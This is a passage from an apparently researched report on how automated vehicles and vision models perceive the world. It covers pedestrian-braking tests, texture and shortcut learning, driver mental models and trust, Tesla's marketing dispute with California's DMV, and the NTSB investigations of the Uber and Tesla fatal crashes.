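IIHS doesn't know which explanation is right, and Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the hardware is inadequate or the algorithms are too brittle. New software can help only if the camera's readings still distinguish a person from the background. The Subaru's results show that equipment already on sale can handle the strips, but the three cars differ in both sensors and software, so comparing them doesn't show which is responsible.

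The black outfit with strips did not match the orange or yellow that road workers usually wear. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, used proper workwear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) describes five runs per condition with each of four cars, again at 40 km/h. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The table shows in how many of the five runs the car avoided the dummy.

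| | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, workwear | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

So high-visibility clothing doesn't defeat these systems in general. At night the Honda gave no warning and didn't brake in any of the five workwear runs, though it had responded in three of the five with ordinary clothes. If clothing made no difference, chance would put all three responses in the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in twelve. That is weak evidence by itself, but the results for the CR-V, another Honda, strengthen it. The Chevrolet's improvement from one response to three could easily be luck.

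The Tesla's daytime runs show that a collision doesn't always mean the car failed to detect the pedestrian. When the dummy wore ordinary clothes, the car warned the driver in all five runs, more than two seconds before the predicted impact, but never applied its emergency brakes. The test driver lifted off the accelerator at each warning, and the electric motor slowed the car enough to avoid the dummy in three runs. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The car had evidently detected something, so the failure came later, in the decision whether to brake.

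### Darkness, fog and unusual scenes

Performance in the dark has improved a good deal. When AAA tested four models in 2019, the cars hit the dummy in all 16 night runs and gave no warning. Newer versions of the same models avoided it in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothing. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports the institute's first night ratings, in which only four of 23 vehicles earned the top grade and more than half got a basic score or no credit. The improvement has not reached every class of vehicle. When IIHS (2026) gave cargo vans and heavy pickups the same tests as passenger cars, marginal and poor ratings were common, although two electric delivery vans earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians.

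To find out how much of the problem lies in the sensors, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, mounted a current production-grade camera and a radar on one car. They compared each sensor's detections of a car-shaped target with the target's true position, known to within two centimetres. At night the camera detected the target much less often and misjudged its distance and speed more, while darkness had no significant effect on the radar. This is because a camera depends on light from elsewhere, while a radar emits its own signal at frequencies far below visible light. Beyond 100 metres, the camera also detected the target less often when it stood at an unusual angle. The team tested only one device of each type, so the exact size of these effects may differ for other products.

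Fog is harder to produce on a test track, so the German motoring club ADAC used an indoor weather hall, where cars approached a stationary vehicle and a crossing pedestrian at 30 km/h. According to 4activeSystems' *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, many cars failed to detect the targets reliably in dense fog, although a Mercedes CLA coped even with fog and darkness together. The company supplied the test dummies, and its account doesn't give the number of cars that failed.

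Other tests put the car in an unusual situation and change many things at once. In July 2025 the Chinese car-information platform Dongchedi tested driver-assistance systems that steer as well as brake. Electrek (2025) lists the six motorway scenarios, which included an unlit car parked across two lanes at night and a boar running across the road. Bridging News reports an average pass rate of about 36% over all scenarios, including those in the city. At night-time roadworks with a truck, 47% of cars avoided danger, and 58% stopped safely for a child running into the road. Fifteen models failed every motorway scenario, while Tesla's cars passed five of the six.

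Electrek notes that each of these scenarios has led to many accidents with human drivers, so the pass rates alone don't show that the machines did worse than people would have. But some of the errors are ones that few people would make. Electrek reports that six cars kept circling a roundabout without ever taking their exit, and that many cars drove on after a crash until the test driver stopped them. Human drivers know to stop after hitting a child, but these cars behaved as if their software had no way to represent a collision.

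A small change to a familiar scenario can change the result. In tests the American Automobile Association published in November 2026, four 2026 models all avoided collisions in the standard left-turn scenario at an intersection. Three failed when another vehicle turned into their path instead, according to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026).

### Texture, shape and shortcuts

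Researchers can run more controlled experiments on image classifiers than on cars, because they can show a classifier any picture and read its answer directly. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, only 22% did, and the other 78% matched the texture.

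The network could use shape. When the researchers retrained it on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless for classification, its share of shape answers rose to 81%. Its original preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, which could be sorted by texture without relying on shape.

*Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) treats this as one case of a general problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good predictor of "cow" in its training pictures. Another network appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, but it relied partly on signs of which hospital had taken the image, since some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients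 than others. In the notation of the previous section, M and C agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, so test pictures from the same source as the training pictures can't reveal the difference.

The bias towards texture has since shrunk. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that its largest model chose shape 87% of the time, not far from the human figure. Models that combine images with language fall in between. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov et al., 2025) found that rewording the question could move the share of shape answers from 49% to 72%. Developers who want more attention to shape can use this, but it also means that such a model's answer about a picture can depend on how the question is worded.

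A model that scores high for shape can still rely on other shortcuts. It might identify a cat by its outline even when the cat has the texture of elephant skin, yet rely on the grass in the background to identify a cow. Researchers can only write separate tests for the shortcuts they have thought of, so they have also developed broader comparisons between people and machines.

### Measuring similarity to people

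One such comparison looks at mistakes. Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both observers are right about a picture or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90% of pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pictures, mostly because both are usually right. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. κ is 0 when they share no more errors than chance would produce and 1 when they always fail on the same pictures.

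In that study, different networks made many of the same errors as one another, but their errors matched people's only slightly more often than expected by chance. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on distorted pictures. The best models matched or passed human accuracy on most of the distortions. Training on much larger collections of pictures also brought their errors closer to human ones, but a substantial difference remained. This difference matters as much as accuracy to someone supervising a machine, because people can more easily guard against mistakes they might make themselves.

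Other measures compare how people and machines organise things. In an odd-one-out task, a person looks at three pictures, say a bus, a lorry and a deer, and picks the one that least belongs. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, so researchers can find the two most similar lists and count the remaining picture as the network's choice. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. Researchers can also score the similarity of every pair of pictures, once from human judgements and once from the network, and correlate the two sets of scores.

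Muttenthaler and colleagues found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) that a network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well its odd-one-out choices matched those of humans. The training data and objective mattered much more.

Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind such choices. They ran the odd-one-out task on a network, then extracted a limited set of dimensions that would reproduce its answers, as earlier researchers had done for people. Human choices depended mostly on meaning, such as whether something was an animal or a tool, while the network relied much more on visual properties such as colour and shape. Many of the network's dimensions looked meaningful at first, but they differed substantially from the human ones when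 compared directly. The main analysis used VGG-16, a design from 2014, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference is in current models.

Training can also deliberately reduce the difference between human and machine perception. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a "teacher" model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to adjust several modern vision models. The adjusted models matched human judgements more closely, on fine distinctions and on broad ones such as living and non-living things. They also performed better on several unrelated tasks and on unfamiliar pictures. These results are some of the best evidence that human-like categories have practical value, which someone who judges systems only by outcomes might doubt. But the gains were on image benchmarks, and a model that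 scores well on all of them could still fail to detect a road worker wearing reflective strips.

### Driving scenes in words

Some concepts that matter on the road depend little on how any single object looks. To understand "the officer is waving me through", a driver has to recognise that the person has authority, follow a movement over time, work out which car it is meant for, and know that it overrides a red light. Models trained on images and text have descriptions of such situations in their training data, and developers hope they will handle these scenes better than systems that rely on a list of object labels.

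Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested several of these models in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* They assembled videos of people signalling to traffic, some acted and some from real streets, with gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and hailing a ride. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed gestures and wrong reports. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39, against an expert baseline of 0.70. The baseline is well below 1, which suggests that some gestures were ambiguous or hard to put into words.

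Correct answers can also be misleading, because a model may not have used the image to reach them. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie et al., 2025) tested 12 models on more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes, using clear images, degraded images and no image. The models often gave plausible answers without an image, drawing on general knowledge or on clues in the question. For example, "Slow down and watch for pedestrians" is reasonable advice at most junctions, whether or not the model has detected anybody. This is another example of shortcut learning, like identifying a cow by the grass behind it.

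Newer models far surpass the ones used in both studies, so the studies' scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. Removing the image is still a good check on later results, because a model that answers equally well without it hasn't shown that it can interpret the scene. A car must also reach its answer in a fraction of a second and act on it, which written questions don't test.

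### From the test track to the road

The Toyota had no failures in its five night runs with workwear, but at 95% confidence that rules out only failure rates above about 45%. The clothing tests also always put a pedestrian in the car's path, so, like the weapon tests that Moyes warned about, they can reveal misses but not false alarms, such as braking for a shadow.

Perez and colleagues did not vary the appearance of the targets in their own experiment, because manufacturers train their sensors to recognise real people and vehicles, while test tracks use artificial targets built to resemble them to cameras and radar. If a tester alters one of these targets, the system may no longer classify it as the real thing. Some of the failures with reflective clothing might therefore be failures to recognise a dummy wearing it, rather than a person, but researchers cannot safely check this with volunteers.

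Manufacturers also know what the standard tests contain. Palao, Schram and colleagues warn in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system tuned to narrow test conditions can score highly but do worse after small, realistic changes. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has responded by widening its tests. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes used to have four test cases and now covers eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact. But about 80% of the score for frontal collisions still comes from the standard range of conditions.

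A track test cannot establish how often a difficult situation occurs. A failure involving reflective strips may be rare for the average driver but a daily danger for a road-repair crew. Earlier IIHS research on real-world crashes found that pedestrian emergency braking cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made almost no difference on dark roads.

Most of these tests leave out the driver's reactions, even though the driver is supposed to compensate for the machine's failures. Molloy and McDermid point out that machine perception is better than human perception in some ways and worse in others, which makes its mistakes hard for a driver to predict. A driver who can easily see a road worker's bright strips has good reason to assume that the car has detected them too.

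## Experiments and surveys on what people think the machine perceives

Drivers can pick up beliefs about what a car perceives from its name, a brochure, a salesperson or months of driving without incident. Surveys can measure how common a belief is, but they are much worse at identifying its cause, because people who buy different cars also differ in other ways. To find the cause, researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of the same machine.

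### What drivers report

Most of this research concerns partial automation, in which the car steers and brakes but a human driver must keep watching the road. According to AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves, which none of them could do.

That survey covered the general public, but IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) found that even many regular users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving: 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. They also said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. With about 200 users per system, each percentage could be off by up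 to seven points, but chance can't explain the gap between ProPILOT Assist and the other two.

Only Nissan's system has "Assist" in its name, but the name may not explain the differences among owners, because the systems and their buyers also differ. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that Super Cruise allows hands-free driving under certain conditions, while the Tesla and Nissan systems in its study required hands on the wheel. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, the journal article on the 2022 survey, concludes that system design seems to contribute but warns that the owner groups were not alike.

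The survey question is also ambiguous. Some of the 53% may have thought the car could detect everything a driver needs to detect. Others may have known that it couldn't and been willing to take the risk. Only the first group has a mental-model gap, and better information would probably have little effect on the second.

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) summarises two other surveys that asked more directly about names. In one, people associated "Autopilot" with a higher level of automation than the names of competing systems. In the other, by Teoh (2020), people were more likely to think that activities other than driving were safe with a system called Autopilot. Buyers can't count on the dealer to correct such impressions. When researchers in the Boston area questioned salespeople for six car brands without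 revealing their purpose, many gave inadequate or inaccurate accounts of safety-critical systems.

### First descriptions and later experience

Singer and Jenness also describe an experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013) on adaptive cruise control, in which 51 people each read one of three descriptions of the same system. One description was accurate, another left out the system's potential problems, and the third added problems that didn't exist. Everyone then used the system on three trips in a driving simulator over six weeks.

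After reading, the groups had very different ideas of what the system could do. Over the three trips their beliefs converged towards the truth, but their trust did not converge. People who had read the flattering description trusted the system at first, but lost trust as they drove and ended with less than either of the other groups. Those who had been warned about imaginary problems started with low trust and gained it.

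*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on this research, attributes the loss of trust to unexpected limitations. The more effort drivers needed to revise their mental model, the less they trusted and accepted the system. This gives car makers a commercial reason not to oversell their systems, provided buyers run into the limitations.

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control. The researchers explained the system, and each person then drove the same route on real roads ten times in two months. Learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. Limitations that the drivers had heard about in training but never experienced tended to drop out of their mental models.

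The two results are consistent if experience corrects only the beliefs it tests. A simulator can expose a driver to several failures in an afternoon, but dangerous failures are rare on an ordinary commute, so each uneventful trip gives the driver a little more reason to forget the warning.

### One car under two names

The clearest evidence on how a system's presentation affects drivers comes from Singer and Jenness's experiment, which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety sponsored. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never used partial automation, and put them in a 2018 Cadillac with its badges covered. Half learned about Super Cruise under the name "DriveAssist", from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half learned about the same system under the name "AutonoDrive", from materials that emphasised what it could do.

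The two versions differed in tone and pictures, but neither contained false statements or left out important safety information. The DriveAssist brochure showed a driver with hands in lap, close to the wheel, while the AutonoDrive one showed a smiling driver with both hands behind her head. The AutonoDrive video had an energetic narrator who read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice. Within each half, a third of the drivers read a booklet, a third watched a video, and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system. All then drove about 31 miles of motorway with the system on, and answered questionnaires before and after.

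| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving: knew that lane lines must be visible | 96% | 76% |
| After driving: knew that the system doesn't respond to vehicles beside the car | 84% | 44% |
| After driving: knew that it doesn't respond to vehicles behind the car | 89% | 69% |
| After driving: thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
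| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |

Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. The AutonoDrive group was still more confident that the car would avoid a collision by itself in all eight situations the researchers described, including a car moving over from the next lane and a deer walking towards the road. Nearly everyone knew the driver's duty, but many misunderstood the reason for it. A driver who thinks the car is watching the next lane may sincerely agree to pay attention and still feel that a short lapse is safe.

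Singer and Jenness expected driving to bring the two groups closer together, and afterwards the groups still differed significantly on only three of the eight collision questions. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist group became more confident in five of the eight situations, not because the AutonoDrive group became more cautious. The share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly believed the system would slow down for a tight curve when its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%. On separate questions about steering and speed control, every significant change in either group was also towards more confidence.

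The route probably explains much of this. It was a wide motorway with light traffic, where the system works well. After half an hour of success, drivers were also confident that the system could handle heavy snow and roadworks with shifted lanes, though the drive had included neither.

The experiment shows that presentation can change beliefs, but it can't isolate the effect of the name, because the name, pictures and tone changed together. The researchers also made many comparisons, so a few of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident on all 18 questions about steering and speed control, significantly so on seven.

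### Do better beliefs make driving safer?

Taking both hands off the wheel isn't necessarily dangerous in a car designed to allow it, so the figures on hands and feet show confidence more than risk. The experiment's one better test came near the end of the outbound leg, when the car left the area in which the system worked and gave control back to the driver without advance warning, using a beep and a flashing red light on the wheel.

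Singer and Jenness had decided in advance to count any response over four seconds as too slow, and by that standard the names made no significant difference. Among AutonoDrive drivers, 23% took more than five seconds, against 6% of DriveAssist drivers, but that is about eight people against two. The form of training had a clearer effect. People who had received the personal demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds, even though they found their training the most useful. They had watched an expert relax at the wheel and may have copied that behavior. The longest times are hard to interpret because the researcher in the passenger seat told drivers to take over if they were slow to do so.

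Simulators allow harsher tests. Singer and Jenness summarise a German experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) with a more advanced system, which drives itself under limited conditions and signals the human to take over when it reaches its limits. Some participants read an introduction written to raise their trust, and others one written to lower it. The high-trust group spent more time looking away from the road. They were less likely to step in when the system's performance was doubtful, slower to take over in an emergency, and more likely to crash.

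Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested how 26 drivers, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, reacted when the system failed. The users' mental model of the system affected their reactions, but the study found no effect of their trust in it. This favours teaching drivers what the system can't detect over simply making them wary of it. With so few participants, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect of trust.

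Information given beforehand can change what drivers do, at least in a simulator and in the short term. None of these experiments was large or long enough to count crashes on real roads. The on-road study of cruise control suggests that the effect of a warning fades unless something reinforces it.

### California's case against Tesla

A regulator can act on a misleading name without waiting for crash statistics, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did with Tesla. According to the department's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), it accused Tesla in November 2023 of advertising its cars as though they could drive themselves. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a description of trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

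After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the marketing misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The department adopted the findings in December 2025, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

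Tesla went further than the order required. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that the company discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January, which also steered owners towards the paid Full Self-Driving system. Tesla then sued the California DMV to reverse the finding, arguing that the department never proved that consumers were confused (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

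The research gives Tesla's argument only limited support. No experiment described above tested Tesla's advertisements on Tesla buyers, and the AutonoDrive study used invented names. But in the surveys, people expected more of a system called "Autopilot" than of competitors with other names, and in the experiment, an optimistic presentation raised expectations even when it included all the warnings. Adding "(Supervised)" may therefore help less than it seems to. The word means that drivers must watch the road, which 88 of Singer and Jenness's 90 participants already knew, and it gives no information about what the car fails to detect.

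Private lawsuits have had less success. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla customers in California to sue as a class, Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports. It did so for lack of proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. This makes it hard to trace a belief to its source, since buyers also hear from friends, salespeople and the news. The same month, Tesla was backing away from the "Full Self-Driving" name in Europe to help get the system approved there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

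The IIHS survey suggests that renaming a system may have only a limited effect. The name "Super Cruise" doesn't imply that the car drives itself, yet Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving.

### Errors that people can learn

People have to learn from experience where a machine fails. This is much easier with some machines than with others, even when they are equally accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with a computer game played by online workers, 25 for each version.

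Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes move along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judges whether each one is defective. The worker can accept Marvin's judgement or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and loses 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

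4p > 16(1 − p), which means p > 0.8.

Workers cannot judge the objects themselves, because the game randomly selects which kinds are defective. They can make money only by learning Marvin's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. In one version, Marvin is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

The workers improved with practice, but unevenly. One worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles after losing money on one, but kept accepting its judgement on small blue circles and losing money. After learning about the blue ones, the worker made a mistake on another red one. The worker concluded only around the 45th object that colour was irrelevant and that small circles were the problem.

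Workers did better when the error boundary was simpler to describe. They earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two unrelated kinds, such as red squares and small circles. They did worse as the number of visible features increased, since each error then had more possible explanations. For a given number of features, they did better when the errors were confined to a more specific kind of object, even though this made the boundary longer to describe.

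The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects in the problem category, but still always right outside it, workers took longer to learn but eventually did. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the category and 15% of those outside it, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

The payments may partly explain that last result. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting earns an average of 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when Marvin is always right. A worker who disliked losing 16 cents could reasonably press "compute" every time without being confused. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

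A machine's errors can also seem random when they aren't. Bansal and colleagues point out that a machine may use features its user can't perceive, so it may distinguish between cases that look the same to the user. A landmine has the opposite problem, since it responds the same way to a soldier and a farmer whom any onlooker could tell apart. A driver can't tell which arrangement of reflective strips will keep the car from braking for a road worker, so the failures look like bad luck and are very hard to learn from.

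The game also made the task easier for players in other ways. They saw the result after every choice, whereas a driver who brakes in time never finds out whether the car would have braked. The errors in the game followed a rule that could be stated in a few words, which is seldom true of a neural network's errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people working with AI.

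### When an improvement makes things worse

Bansal and colleagues report from separate experiments that a software update can make an AI more accurate but still reduce the performance of the human and AI together, because the update can leave the user's mental model out of date.

Suppose, for example, that Marvin is wrong about 20 objects in every 100, all of them small circles. A worker who has learned this overrides those 20 and accepts the other 80, which earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents under the game's payments. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Marvin now gets the small circles right but is wrong about 15 large squares. The worker doesn't know this and keeps accepting the same 80 objects. Of these, 65 earn 4 cents each and 15 lose 16 cents each, so the worker earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents.

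If the update had instead fixed five of the small circles and changed nothing else, accuracy would also have risen to 85%, and the worker would still have earned 320 cents. The researchers measure the difference between the updates by their backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The first update scores 65 out of 80, or 81%, and the second scores 100%. They recommend that developers penalise new errors during training, even if this lowers accuracy slightly.

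That advice seems sound for partial automation, because the driver has to catch the errors. It is less persuasive for a driverless taxi, because a passenger who can't intervene gains nothing from familiar errors and would be better off with fewer errors. A pedestrian who has learned how the taxis behave at a particular crossing is closer to the driver's position.

### Showing people varied cases

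Developers can choose examples that show users the boundary, so that users don't have to discover it by losing money or nearly crashing. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022), Serena Booth and colleagues reviewed 35 earlier works on teaching between people and robots, and compared the methods in those works with two established theories of how humans learn concepts.

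The variation theory of learning holds that people notice a feature when it changes against a background that stays the same. The theory of analogical transfer holds that people work out a general rule by comparing examples and finding the structure they share. On both theories, people learn little from a series of similar successes about what those successes depended on, because the series contains no contrast.

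This fits the worker with the small circles, who saw the red and blue ones at different times and learned two separate rules. Seeing them side by side, both with the wrong answer, might have shown the worker that colour didn't matter. It also fits the Cadillac drivers, who had half an hour of nearly unbroken success and became more confident about situations they hadn't seen.

For the apple-picking robot, a demonstration designed this way would start with a red apple on a bare table, which the robot would pick up. The demonstrator would then swap it for a green apple, changing nothing else, and the robot would do nothing. A red ball in the same place would make the arm move again. These three trials would teach the manager more about the circle rule than watching the robot pick 500 red apples.

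Booth and colleagues offer a review and design suggestions, but no trial showing that operators taught this way make fewer mistakes. The method also depends on a demonstrator who already knows which features matter to the machine. A demonstrator who hasn't thought to vary the reflective strips, for example, can't warn operators about them.

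## Accident investigations

Accident investigators can often read logs that outside testers rarely see, which record what the machine detected, how it labelled each object and what it planned to do. A good investigation can therefore find the step at which the machine's representation differed from the human concept. It may also record what the people involved believed.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

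On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road with street lighting, more than 100 metres from the nearest crossing. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

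| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
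| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A person watching from the car would have understood that Herzberg was crossing the road, even without measuring her position as precisely as the lidar did. The software did not predict this until she was in front of the car.

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a goal attached to its label, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It therefore predicted that an object newly labelled a "vehicle" would stay where it was. If the label lasted a little longer, it predicted that the object would travel along the lane. Herzberg had been moving sideways for several seconds, but the software discarded the evidence of this each time her label changed.

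The software also didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road when they were away from a marked crossing. It could still predict that they would cross from their measured speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing. One sentence in the NTSB report supports that reading. But in the report's fuller description, the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere and only failed to give them a goal, and the wrong labels came from the general difficulty of identifying objects. The missing goal clearly contributed to the bad predictions, but it may not explain the wrong labels.

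Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians to cross in the middle of the block, and operators told investigators that they sometimes encountered this. The company's prediction software did not account for it.

### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, because avoiding Herzberg now required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². It then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second.

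When the one-second delay ended, the car still could not avoid a collision without exceeding its braking limit. In that case, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently when there was no need. It had accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms and relied on the operator to handle them. Removing the pause alone might not have helped much, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. At that rate the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is more time than remained before the crash.

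After the crash, Uber removed the pause, raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the updated software. The new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

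This result shows that the sensor readings in this crash contained the difference the software needed to detect, unlike cases in which two situations give the same reading and no algorithm can tell them apart. But Uber ran the simulation itself, months after learning exactly which case the software had to handle, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would perform in the next unfamiliar case.

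The Volvo's own emergency braking was off during the tests, partly because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle gave similar results. Volvo's standard system would probably have protected her better than Uber's experimental one.

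### What the operator expected

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log recorded no such activity.

The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor, finding that the operator of the Uber test car was trained and knew how the system worked. It attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely the more reliable it seems. Uber's test cars had already travelled the route about 50,000 times. A better explanation of the sensors would have done little to help her, since she may have known that the car could miss a pedestrian and simply not expected it to happen that night.

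Uber had a poor mental model of its operators. Its design depended on an operator watching constantly, although research had long shown that people are bad at sustained monitoring. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely looked at video from the driver-facing camera. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

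Investigators could not establish what Herzberg believed. She may not have noticed the car, may have misjudged its speed, or may have assumed it would brake for her. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which could have impaired her judgement.

### Did a Tesla mistake a truck for a cloud?

A crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016 is a widely repeated example of machine misperception. Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S was travelling at 119 km/h under Autopilot, the company's partial automation, when a truck turned left across the road. The car went under the trailer without braking, and Brown died. Smart and colleagues, citing a newspaper story, blame "a sensor system that thought a truck was a cloud" and give this as their example of a syntactic failure.

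The NTSB investigation doesn't support the claim that the car labelled the truck a cloud. The car's data contained no record that it had identified the truck as anything. Investigators recovered some camera images from its memory card, but none from the crash, so nobody can check what the camera recorded. The story may have grown out of Tesla's first statement, which Dobbe quotes, that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". Tesla was explaining a failure to detect the truck, which is different from labelling it a cloud.

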